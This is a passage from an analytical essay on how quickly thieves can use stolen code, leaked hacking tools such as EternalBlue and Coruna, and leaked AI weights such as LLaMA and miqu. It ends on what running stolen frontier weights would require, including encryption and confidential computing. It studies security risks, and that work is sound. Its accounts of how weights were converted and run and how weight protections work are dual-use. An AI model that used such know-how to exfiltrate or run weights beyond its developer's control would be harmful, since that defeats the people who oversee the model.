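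Huawei is the only possible exception, and Cisco disputed its story. If the story is true, Huawei used the code without Cisco's engineers, but it was adding one module to an operating system its own staff already understood. A company without an operating system would have had a much harder task.

The engineers seem to have mattered most when the code had to fit into a new product. The former Motorola engineers did more for Hytera than Karabasevic did for Sinovel, whose turbines already had the right hardware. Xu's case shows that an engineer who knows the code can get it running by himself, but he still needs a company to turn it into a product customers will buy.

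AllRide is a less certain example than it looks. Huang had led WeRide's hardware team, so he may not have known WeRide's source code nearly as well as the people who wrote it. But he had been a senior software architect at another company, and AllRide already had software engineers when he arrived. If the code in the video was WeRide's, those engineers may have contributed as much to the speed as he did.

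### Which thefts reach a courtroom

Victims usually discover that their code was stolen when they see a product that uses it. Cadence's engineer recognised his own bug in Avant!'s software, and AMSC's technicians found their code in a turbine that should have stopped. If a company steals code, struggles with it for three years and gives up, the victim may never find out. Successful thefts are therefore overrepresented in published cases.

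The bias is stronger if judges treat speed as evidence. Davila's reasoning in the WeRide case was sensible, but it makes a company that uses stolen code quickly more likely to lose in court than one that uses it slowly. It also makes the case nearly useless for measuring how fast thieves work, because the judge inferred the theft partly from the company's speed.

Suppose seven companies steal the same program. All the figures are invented.

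| Thief | Months to a working product | Does the theft reach court? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Yes |
| B | 8 | Yes |
| C | 18 | Yes |
| D | 30 | No, it rewrites the code so thoroughly that the victim notices nothing |
| E | 6 | No, it uses the program only in its own factory |
| F | Never, it can't get the code to run | No |
| G | Never, it runs the code but abandons the product | No |

The three thieves in the court cases took 4, 8 and 18 months, a median of 8, and two of them finished within a year. Among all seven thieves, the median is 18 months, and only three finished within a year. Someone who read only the court cases would therefore think the thieves were more than twice as fast as they were.

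The bias could also make thieves look slower than they are. Thief E was quick but stayed out of court because it never sold anything. If F and G had also used the program privately after six months, the true median would be six months, slightly below the median in the court cases. A trading firm is a realistic example of a private user, because it can profit from stolen code for years without showing its software to anyone outside the company.

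For the kinds of software in most of these cases, failures probably outnumber quick private successes. Companies that make radios, routers or chip-design software usually want to sell them, so a victim can buy a copy and examine it. Published cases are therefore more likely to exaggerate the speed of a typical theft than to understate it. Nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how many thefts have gone undetected.

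Legal delays also skew the published cases toward older thefts. Motorola did not sue until seven years after Hytera's launch, so some companies that stole code recently may already be selling products without having been caught. Leaving them out doesn't obviously make the time from theft to product look shorter or longer.

The Sinovel case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a well-prepared thief can work than of how long thieves usually take. Hytera's two years may be closer to normal for a company that must build most of a product around the code. The evidence for that is thin, because the limits for Avant! and Huawei allow anything from a few months to about four years.

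## Stolen hacking tools reused without their authors

Spies and criminals have repeatedly used stolen hacking tools without help from the people who wrote them, whereas almost everyone accused of stealing commercial code had help from somebody who already knew it. The tools also run on ordinary computers, so the new users did not need special hardware like Sinovel's turbines. These cases are therefore the best evidence of how useful software is without its engineers.

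Many of the tools contain exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to do something a device's owner has not allowed. The software's maker can repair the flaw with a patch, but the patch protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet, usually because the maker doesn't know about it.

### Tools that anyone could download

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code and working exploits. Within days, criminals were using one of the exploits against people who had Adobe's Flash Player in their web browsers. They changed little except the malicious program that the exploit delivered.

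The larger leak came from a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. In August 2016 it offered to auction tools from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for hackers believed to work for the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 it published a large collection of the tools, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows.

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 28 days later. It was ransomware, a program attackers use to scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them, and it spread using EternalBlue. It disrupted hospitals in England and businesses around the world, and the US government later blamed North Korea. NotPetya, another destructive attack that used the leaked tools, followed in June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. Itkin and Cohen's *The Story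 of Jian* (2021) puts the damage from WannaCry in the hundreds of millions.

The first reuse may have come before WannaCry, the widely noticed attack 28 days after the leak. Many attackers rushed to use the leaked tools, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec.

WannaCry's makers made their mistakes mostly in the parts they had added themselves. A British researcher halted much of the outbreak on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The program also showed most victims the same few payment addresses, so the attackers could not easily tell who had paid. The stolen exploit seems to have worked much better than the ransomware built around it.

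### Chinese copies made before the leak

At least two Chinese espionage groups had versions of the American tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. One of them, Buckeye (also known as APT3), attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the leak. It used a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

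CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, wrote that nobody knew how Buckeye had obtained the tool. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have built its own version from network traffic it captured during an American attack. But Buckeye's DoublePulsar was newer than the leaked one, and Symantec thinks the original authors may have written the extra code that disguised it. Buckeye may therefore have copied DoublePulsar mostly unchanged and rebuilt only the exploit that installed it.

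Buckeye's first version worked only on 32-bit Windows computers and couldn't uninstall DoublePulsar afterwards. By September 2016 Buckeye had a version that also worked on 64-bit computers and newer releases of Windows, but on 64-bit computers it installed Buckeye's own program instead of DoublePulsar. Perhaps Buckeye had never captured a 64-bit copy of DoublePulsar and found it easier to write a replacement than to port the copy it had.

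Buckeye didn't have the Equation Group's engineers, but it had very good engineers of its own. Its exploit also relied on a second Windows flaw, which the leaked American tools did not use and which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019. A group that can find such flaws itself has a lot of what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

Buckeye appeared to stop work in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But somebody was still using the exploit and DoublePulsar in September 2018, with different malicious software. Buckeye may have continued in secret or given the tools to another group.

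The other Chinese group, APT31, copied an American exploit called EpMe. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the Israeli security company Check Point, named the copy Jian. They found that both programs arranged certain data in memory the same way and used the same arbitrary values, including two characters that made no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The exploit would have worked with other values, so two teams are unlikely to have chosen the same ones independently.

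APT31 had the American program's actual files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Check Point's *Jian*, a short summary of the research, suggests that the group captured the files during an American operation against a Chinese target, found them on another network it was watching, or broke into the Equation Group's own systems. In the first two cases the files would almost certainly have been object code, since an intruder has no reason to carry source code into a victim's network.

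| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Date of the American files that later leaked | Mid-2013 |
| Earliest date in APT31's copy | 27 October 2014 |
| APT31 compiles the complete tool | 6 May 2015 |
| Microsoft patches the flaw | 14 March 2017 |
| The Shadow Brokers publish the American original | 14 April 2017 |

Nobody knows when APT31 captured the files. If it had the same version that later leaked, it took at most about 23 months to complete its own tool, and may have taken far less. The 191 days between the two dates in the copy aren't a good measure of how long the work took, because the exploit may already have worked in October 2014. The later date is for the packaging that APT31 added.

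The copy contains signs that APT31 did not fully understand the code. It left in instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe's developers had a reason to include these instructions, because they used the same part of the code in another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 also changed how the program numbered versions of Windows, but stopped halfway, so the number 0 meant both "invalid" and a real version. Itkin and Cohen think APT31's developers were afraid of breaking the code. A message left in for testing also wrongly called the flaw an "overflow", though this may be a language mistake.

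Jian worked despite all this. The numbering error affected only 32-bit computers, while the sample that Itkin and Cohen examined was for 64-bit ones. APT31 used Jian from 2015 until the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and reported it to Microsoft. APT31 apparently could not recover all of the original authors' reasoning from the captured files, but recovered enough to build a useful tool.

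### The Trenchant manager who sold to a Russian broker

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, its Australian general manager, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced on 24 February 2026. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. His contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

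The US government identified the buyer as Operation Zero, The Record reports. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, said the broker had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code held by a South Korean broker as code he had written and sold, but he still went on to sell at least one more tool, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*.

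The resale is therefore well established, but how anyone used the tools is not. A prosecutor said they "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices", which describes what the tools could do, not an actual attack. The court papers don't identify the tools, so outsiders cannot match them to known attacks. The date of the South Korean broker's use is also unknown, but it came while Williams was still selling, so probably within about three years of his first sale.

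Williams's case also differs from those in which the authors gave no help. He had written some of the code, and his contracts with the Russian broker included regular payments for follow-on support. The broker evidently expected to need him after delivery, perhaps to keep the exploits working when the targeted software changed. The South Korean broker may have had no contact with him, but it could have received his help through the Russian broker.

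### One iPhone kit and its successive users

Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, passed from one user to another without any sign that its authors went with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using the kit against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites.

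The suspected Russian group used the same software as the first user to deliver the same exploits. The criminals also reused the exploits unchanged, but added a new program that stole cryptocurrency. Some of the messages in that program contained emojis and read as though a language model had written them, so the criminals may have had an AI system's help writing it.

On at least one occasion they also mistakenly installed the version of the kit meant for testing, which let researchers read all the exploits and their internal names. Google learned the name Coruna this way. The kit still infected phones despite the error. Jacobs reports in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* that iVerify, a mobile security company, estimates that attackers compromised tens of thousands of them.

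The kit was so well documented that new users may not have needed its authors' help. The exploits came with extensive explanations and comments in native English, and the kit automatically chose the right exploit for each phone. The Hytera engineers who sent Chia 12 questions about Motorola's radios had a much harder time.

Coruna probably came from Trenchant too. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes TechCrunch's reporting that, according to two former L3Harris employees, Trenchant developed at least part of it. Nobody has established that Williams sold it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next, and suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

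Other criminals were still using related kits in late 2026. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe an operation that bought online advertisements and attacked the iPhones of people who tapped on them. Between 12 May and 17 November they linked more than 480 advertising domains to it. Its operators used exploit kits written by others, from the Coruna family and another called DarkSword.

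### How quickly the new users managed it

For a public leak, the time until reuse is counted from the day of publication, but for a secret theft, outsiders may not know when the new user received the tool.

| Tool and new user | Time to first observed reuse | What the new user did |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit, criminals | Days after publication | Used it nearly as it was |
| EternalBlue, WannaCry's makers | 28 days after publication | Built it into a new program |
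| DoublePulsar and its exploit, Buckeye | Unknown | Probably rebuilt the exploit, then improved it |
| EpMe, APT31 | Unknown, perhaps under 23 months | Rebuilt it from captured files |
| Trenchant's tools, South Korean broker | Probably within three years of the first sale | Unknown |
| Coruna, suspected Russian group | About five months after Google first saw the kit | Used it as it was |
| Coruna, criminals in China | About ten months after Google first saw the kit | Kept the exploits and added a new payload |

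The two public leaks produced the fastest known reuse, but that doesn't mean their users were more skilled than Buckeye or APT31. When anyone can download a tool, the first observed reuse is the work of whoever happens to be fastest. Suppose 200 groups download the same files, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of getting them to work within a month. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

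1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. A single thief with the same abilities would have a 1 per cent chance. (The numbers are invented, and real groups also copy one another, which can make reuse spread faster still.) WannaCry's 28 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long one particular thief would need with a secretly stolen copy.

The dates also depend on what security companies happen to see. APT31 copied an American tool in 2014, but Itkin and Cohen only reported it in 2021. The first use of any of these tools may have come well before the first observed use, and failed attempts, as with commercial code, rarely become public.

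### Why a stolen product is harder to use

A hacking tool can be useful even if it is unreliable. If an exploit works against one phone in five, a criminal who tries it on 10,000 phones gets into 2,000 of them. But a fire service would not buy a radio that carried only one call in five. APT31 could leave half-finished changes in Jian because it had no customers to satisfy, whereas Hytera had to spend months testing even the code it had finished.

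The tools are also much smaller than most commercial products. Each exploit does one job, and a new user can quickly check whether it worked. In this respect, hacking tools are much more like Sinovel's upgrade than Hytera's radio.

Patches, by contrast, may make reuse look faster than it would be for a product that patches don't affect. Hytera sold radios containing stolen code for ten years, but an exploit becomes less useful as people repair the flaw, so its new users have a reason to hurry. The decline can still be slow. WannaCry spread through EternalBlue 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw. Apple fixed the newest of Coruna's browser flaws in January 2024, nearly two years before the criminals in China were seen using the kit, and they still found enough old iPhones to attack.

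Support matters more if the new users want to keep attacking up-to-date devices, because they then need someone who can find another flaw and adapt the old tool to use it. Buckeye could do this without the original authors. The suspected Russian group and the criminals who used Coruna may not have needed to, because the kit already covered more than four years of iPhone software. The Russian broker paid Williams for continuing support, which suggests that even a specialist in exploits thought the files alone might not be enough for long.

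## AI model weights that leaked, and how soon others ran them

Between 2022 and 2024, three sets of AI model weights leaked to the public, and outsiders were running each of them within about four days. They belonged to NovelAI, a small American company, Meta, and Mistral, a French AI developer. These leaks are the closest precedents for the theft of a frontier model's weights, but the models were small compared with the leading models of 2026 and used designs that were already public. Anyone could download the leaked weights, as with the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published.

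### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI software that writes stories and draws pictures. It built its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns written descriptions into images, on anime drawings. The image service opened on 3 October 2022. Three days later, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), hackers attacked NovelAI's server and published the model and its training code.

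The leak also seems to have included some of the software that ran the service. In a takedown notice published by GitHub (2022), a website where programmers share code, NovelAI's owner complained that a user had pasted its backend, Hydra, into a public project and added links to the leaked model. The company had caught this user once before. The notice is dated 30 November, nearly eight weeks after the theft, and lists 23 copies of the project that other people had made.

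Most people didn't need Hydra, because free software for running Stable Diffusion already existed. According to a 10 October entry in a log of the days after the leak on novelai.dev, a Chinese-language guide, the newest version of one such program, the WebUI, would start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. Others therefore probably first ran the leaked model within four days, and possibly within hours, since the entry describes an improvement to a program people were already using.

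Getting the same pictures as NovelAI's customers took a little more work. Stable Diffusion processes the user's description with a program called CLIP, which has a series of layers. The standard software uses the output of the last layer, but NovelAI had changed its model to use the layer before that. Someone who didn't know this could still run the weights, but the pictures would be worse. The missing activation function in the two-weight example causes the same kind of error.

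The remedy was to set "CLIP skip" to 2, as NovelAI told users when it later published the weights of its oldest anime model, presumably the one that had leaked. NovelAI left some components out of the download because users could copy them from the original Stable Diffusion.

On 11 October, five days after the theft, the WebUI gained another setting, which changes the random numbers the program uses to make a picture. According to novelai.dev, the right value brought the results close to those of NovelAI's own service. The site also reported that users could now train hypernetworks, small add-on networks that alter a model's output, so they could adapt the stolen model as well as run it.

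The leak soon affected people who drew for a living. Zhang and colleagues studied 197,068 orders on a leading Chinese website where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. Artists in China had little access to foreign image generators until the leaked model and its tutorials spread on Chinese social media. The researchers compared how orders for anime characters and orders for wallpaper, which the model could not draw, changed after the leak. They report that the average price of the anime drawings fell by 64 per cent, while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent.

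These can't all be ordinary percentages, because the first two would leave revenue about 20 per cent lower:

(1 − 0.64) × (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.80

The figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, a common way to estimate such effects, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. In that case, the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

On either reading, a stolen model changed a market within the four months or so of data after the leak. Artists who had joined the website before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it, so the leak probably mainly benefited established artists who could now work faster. Some of the effect may have come from Stable Diffusion itself, which anyone could already download for free.

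### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta published the inference code but gave the weights only to approved applicants from research, government and civil society. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

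On 4 March, about a day after the link appeared, David Rose wrote on Twitter that he had finished the download and loaded the smallest model, which used about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. He added that he was "really not sure" about the model's first answer. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces his message.

His doubts were reasonable, because LLaMA was trained to continue text, and a model like that may respond to a question with more questions. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned it to follow instructions and announced the result, Alpaca, on 13 March. They held back the trained weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

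Stanford released Alpaca ten days after LLaMA's weights leaked, but the Stanford team may well have had Meta's permission to use LLaMA. If so, the delay is better measured from Meta's announcement of LLaMA, 17 days before Alpaca's release.

It is also hard to say when outsiders first had LLaMA, because Meta had been sending it to people for days before the link appeared. A programmer known as shawwn (2023), whom The Verge interviewed on 6 March about his part in sharing the models, said he had downloaded them from Facebook, not 4chan. Any one of the many approved users could have shared the files without breaking into Meta's computers.

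### The Mistral model called miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted a language model with about 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. VentureBeat reports that the model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people soon guessed that it came from Mistral.

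Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The leaked copy was watermarked, and the model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to take it down. He joked in a comment that the person who posted it "might consider attribution", according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

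Only the weights leaked, and not at full precision. Mistral had quantised the copy, which means it had rounded the weights to save memory. If a weight is 0.4871 and the nearest value the smaller format allows is 0.5, the file stores 0.5, and nobody can recover the 0.4871 from it. The rounded model still works, though usually a little less well.

The files were in a format for llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov first published in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Anyone with llama.cpp and enough memory could use miqu as soon as the download finished. Fine-tuning it was harder because the usual training software expected a different format. A user called 152334H converted the files by writing the rounded weights out in the longer format and rearranging them into the order that software needed.

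This was a small porting job, and people made mistakes in it. Somebody else had already published a conversion, but 152334H thought it had put some of the weights in the wrong order. In the earlier example of a unit with two weights, swapping them changes the result from −2 to

(−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) = −0.5

152334H checked the new conversion by giving both versions of the model the same request. The two answers began with the same words and then diverged, which 152334H described as a rough but not complete match.

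*miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a page from the AI model host Featherless, dates this conversion to 30 January, two days after the leak. Featherless' *MiquMaid v1 70B* (2024) and Undi95's own listing, *MiquMaid*, both date the first known derivative to 31 January. The Featherless page describes it as a quick, experimental fine-tune by two developers, Undi and IkariDev. They had modified Mistral's model by the day Mistral confirmed the leak.

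A user called spuuntries also put MiquMaid on Replicate, a company that runs models on its own computers for customers, under the name *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*. People ran it there about 14,100 times. 152334H's licence for the converted weights forbade anyone to merge them with another model's without permission. The licence doesn't seem to have deterred many people, since the model's page later listed 50 merges, along with 25 fine-tuned versions.

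### Why a few days were enough

| Model | What leaked | First known run by outsiders | First known adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, about 1 billion weights | Weights, training code and some of the software behind the service | At most 4 days | Users had a tool for adapting it after 5 days |
| LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion weights | Weights; Meta had already published the inference code | About 1 day | Alpaca, after about 10 days, perhaps with Meta's permission |
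| miqu, about 70 billion weights | Rounded weights | At most about 2 days | MiquMaid, after about 3 days |

People could run the models soon after they leaked because somebody had already written the inference code. Such code has to match the model's architecture exactly, including the number and size of its layers and the order of the calculations. Writing it for an unfamiliar model can be a lot of work. But miqu had the same architecture as Llama 2, so 152334H could load the converted weights in a few lines of Python, using the ordinary Llama code in a public software library.

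Like Sinovel, the people who downloaded miqu already had what the files were made to work with, which in their case was free software that thousands of people were using. They did not need help from anyone who had worked for Mistral.

A thief would not have this advantage if the architecture were secret, and the three leaks don't show how much longer it would then take to run the model. The closest case is NovelAI's modified version of Stable Diffusion. Users worked around the changes within days, but the changes were small, the leaked code contained them, and NovelAI described them publicly. A thief who had only the weights of a model with many unpublished features would have far less information to work from.

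None of the leaks involved a covert user either. As with EternalBlue, the first run shows only what the fastest of many downloaders could do. The downloaders could also correct one another's work in public, as 152334H did with the faulty conversion, whereas a company hiding a theft can't ask strangers for help. I don't think this affects the time to first run much, because Rose and 152334H each seem to have got a model working on their own. A competent company with a suitable computer could probably have done the same within a week. Secrecy would matter more if the company wanted to sell the model to customers, who might recognise it by its answers or, as with miqu, by its prompt format.

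DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model of 2025, is also much larger, with 671 billion weights, about ten times as many as LLaMA's largest version or miqu. Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading closed models. Rose could run the smallest LLaMA at home, but a model as large as R1 needs several powerful processors working together, and dividing the work among them is itself an engineering job.

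### How quickly companies put published models into service

Open-weight releases are a better guide to how quickly professional engineers can deploy a large model. They show roughly the fastest deployment a thief could hope for, because the developer publishes instructions and working code with the weights to help others run the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes R1 as performing comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Only 12 days after the release, on 1 February, Huawei's cloud business and the hosting company SiliconFlow announced a service that ran R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even though most developers write AI software for Nvidia's chips first.

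But the engineers had a head start, because R1 has the same architecture as V3, a model DeepSeek had released on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek's announcement of V3 already listed MindIE, Huawei's inference software for Ascend chips, among the programs that could run it. The service launched 37 days after V3's release, but the work probably took longer than that, because MindIE could hardly have supported V3 on the day of its release unless Huawei's engineers had worked on it beforehand.

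OpenAI prepared its partners even more thoroughly. It said it had worked with hosting companies and chip makers before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Several outside companies offered the models the same day, including Cerebras and Groq, which used chips of their own design instead of Nvidia's. Because the work with partners began before the release, the same-day launches don't show how long the engineering took.

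A thief would get no such help, but he would benefit from the work hosting companies have already done for published models if the stolen model resembled one of them. He might also accept a slow service that sometimes crashed if he wanted the model for his own staff, whereas a hosting company must serve thousands of customers at once without failing.

A developer cannot recall copies of a leaked model, just as it cannot recall copies of an openly released one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the company hosting a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once. A thief's copy would keep its faults unless the thief repaired them, and it would not receive the developer's later improvements. Mensch made a similar point about miqu when he said Mistral had made good progress since training it.

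### Leaks and break-ins in 2025 and 2026

As of 7 October 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its frontier model weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. As with source code, a thief who used the weights only in private might escape notice, and a developer that noticed the theft might not announce it.

On 31 March 2026 the American developer Anthropic confirmed that it had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its Claude models work on software projects. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake and said the leak was "not a security breach", according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). The Claude models' weights did not leak, according to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*.

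People who downloaded Claude Code got Anthropic's techniques for directing a model but still needed a model, whereas people who downloaded miqu got a model and ran it with public software. Claude Code's downloaders still spread the code quickly. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, and one programmer used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Rewriting code to disguise it took Hytera's engineers a lot of effort in 2008, and AI tools may now do much of that work.

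In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into software that programmers commonly install. Notebookcheck (2026) names GitHub, OpenAI and Mistral as confirmed victims and reports that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and internal source code. The group then offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for no more than $25,000, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

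Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the attackers had not reached its core code or its research systems, as TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports. The size of the haul supports this, at least for the weights. TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 gigabytes of material. Even at five bits per weight, a model as large as miqu takes up far more:

70 billion × 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 44 billion bytes, or 44 gigabytes

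Five gigabytes could hold only a very small model, but the sellers said the code included systems for training and fine-tuning. If so, a buyer could have learned something about how Mistral makes its models, and the code might help someone who later obtained the weights.

In other incidents, people used a model without permission while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. In April 2026, Fortune covered a report that outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through one of the company's vendors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such intruders can use the model immediately, without their own inference code or chips. But they lose access when the developer closes the account, and the developer may have a record of everything they asked.

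Anthropic has also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. Such a firm collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It must already have a model worth training, and the result may be worse than the original, but it does not have to deal with an unfamiliar architecture, because its own engineers designed the model it trains.

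## What a thief would need to run stolen frontier weights

The people who downloaded miqu had it running within about two days, because its design was public, free software could load it, and the file fitted on hardware they could buy. A company that stole a leading closed model's weights could not count on any of this. It would need every weight in readable form, the model's design, software to run the model, and enough suitable chips. The company would also have to build a product around the model to sell its services.

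RAND says that an attacker who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. That is about right for a firm that runs large models every day, since it already has the software and the staff. Most other thieves would need to find those too.

### A complete copy that the thief can read

Hytera copied the parts of Motorola's software that it wanted and wrote the rest. A thief with half of a model's weights can't do the same, because engineers can't write the missing weights by hand. The thief would have to replace them through more training, which may cost nearly as much as training a new model if much of the original is missing.

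The files are also big. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumes that a leading model's weights take up about 2 terabytes, and RAND expects files of this size to be easier to guard, because their owner has a better chance of noticing or stopping a copy. A valuable secret about how to train a model might fill 1 kilobyte. (Dean calls this about a million times less data, but his own figures make it two billion.)

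Dean wrote his forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, China's hackers think they may get only one chance to steal the weights, because the American developer will notice the theft and tighten its security. Y.T. Kok, by contrast, could go back into Motorola's systems for months. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, wouldn't be surprised if weight thieves also got several chances, because good security is hard.

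If a developer encrypts its weights, a stolen copy is useless without the key. AMSC encrypted the software in its turbines, but Sinovel obtained the source code and could compile an unencrypted copy. Weights can't be compiled from source code in this way. The nearest equivalent is to train the model again, which takes the original data, methods and computing power. Encryption should therefore delay a thief of weights for longer than it delayed Sinovel, unless the thief also gets the key.

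The key can also depend on the hardware. Some of Nvidia's accelerators, chips designed for the calculations in AI models, have a feature called confidential computing. The developer stores the weights encrypted. Before a processor can load them, it has to use a secret built into the chip to prove that it is genuine and set up as the developer requires. A separate computer then sends it the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's other programs can't normally read. A thief who copies the encrypted file to his own servers won't receive the key. The water heater's maker could similarly write firmware that starts only on circuit boards with the maker's own security chip.

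Dean guessed in April 2025 that leading American developers probably relied on this feature for key parts of their security. He still thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably withstand nothing stronger than opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, partly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. Confidential computing suits a server that only answers customers' questions, but it is harder to combine with research because staff who study or retrain a model need more direct access to its weights. RAND argues that most people who use the weights at work don't need to read them freely, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

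Dean expected developers to start defending their weights against organised criminals and disloyal staff in 2026. By February 2026, some had committed to this and others had made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Dean thought developers who reached that level would need about another year, with top-priority help from the government, to keep out the most capable states.

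### The architecture, the tokenizer and the inference code

A thief who managed to take the weights would probably have the architecture too. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need to know, and an engineer can memorize it. The thief might also infer it from how the weights are arranged.

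Knowing the architecture isn't enough to get a model running properly. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant recalled that Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of effort to get working, even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. The thief's engineers might have as many questions as Roger Zhang had for Chia about Motorola's radios. But they could answer some by experiment, because a model with a badly wrong setting immediately produces nonsense.

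Small mistakes are more dangerous because the thief may not notice them. Another participant noted that language models are oddly resilient, so one with the wrong activation function might still work. The thief could then be using a worse model than the one he stole without knowing it, like the people who downloaded NovelAI's model before they found the right CLIP setting. He can compare his copy's answers with the original's, but only once the original has been released to customers.

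The thief also needs the model's original tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. Suppose the original tokenizer turns "heater" into 4,812, but the thief's turns it into 977, the original's number for "violin". The model would then answer a question about heaters as if it were about violins. The tokenizer is probably the easiest item on the list to obtain, because it is a small file and some developers publish theirs to let customers estimate their bills.

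Stealing the developer's inference code would save the thief from writing his own, but the code may not run as it stands. A leading developer writes this code for its own data centres, so it may depend on a storage system, a network and chips that the thief doesn't have. His engineers would then have to adapt it, as Hytera's engineers adapted Motorola's timer to a different transmitter. Alternatively, they could modify one of the free programs that run open-weight models. That could take days if the stolen model resembles a published one, as miqu did. If it has many unpublished features, we can't tell from the leaks how long the work would take.

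### How many accelerators the weights fill

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the accelerators' own memory. Mistral Large 4, a recent model from the company whose older model leaked as miqu, has 1.05 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At one byte each, they take up

1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes

Eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each have 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the weights just fit. The file's size depends on how precisely it stores each weight. Rounding each weight to half a byte saves space but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

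| Bytes per weight | Size of the weights | Fewest 141-gigabyte accelerators | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 525 gigabytes | 4 | 39 gigabytes |
| 1 | 1,050 gigabytes | 8 | 78 gigabytes |
| 2 | 2,100 gigabytes | 15 | 15 gigabytes |

At two bytes per weight, engineers would probably use sixteen accelerators, because fifteen would leave little spare memory and servers commonly come with eight.

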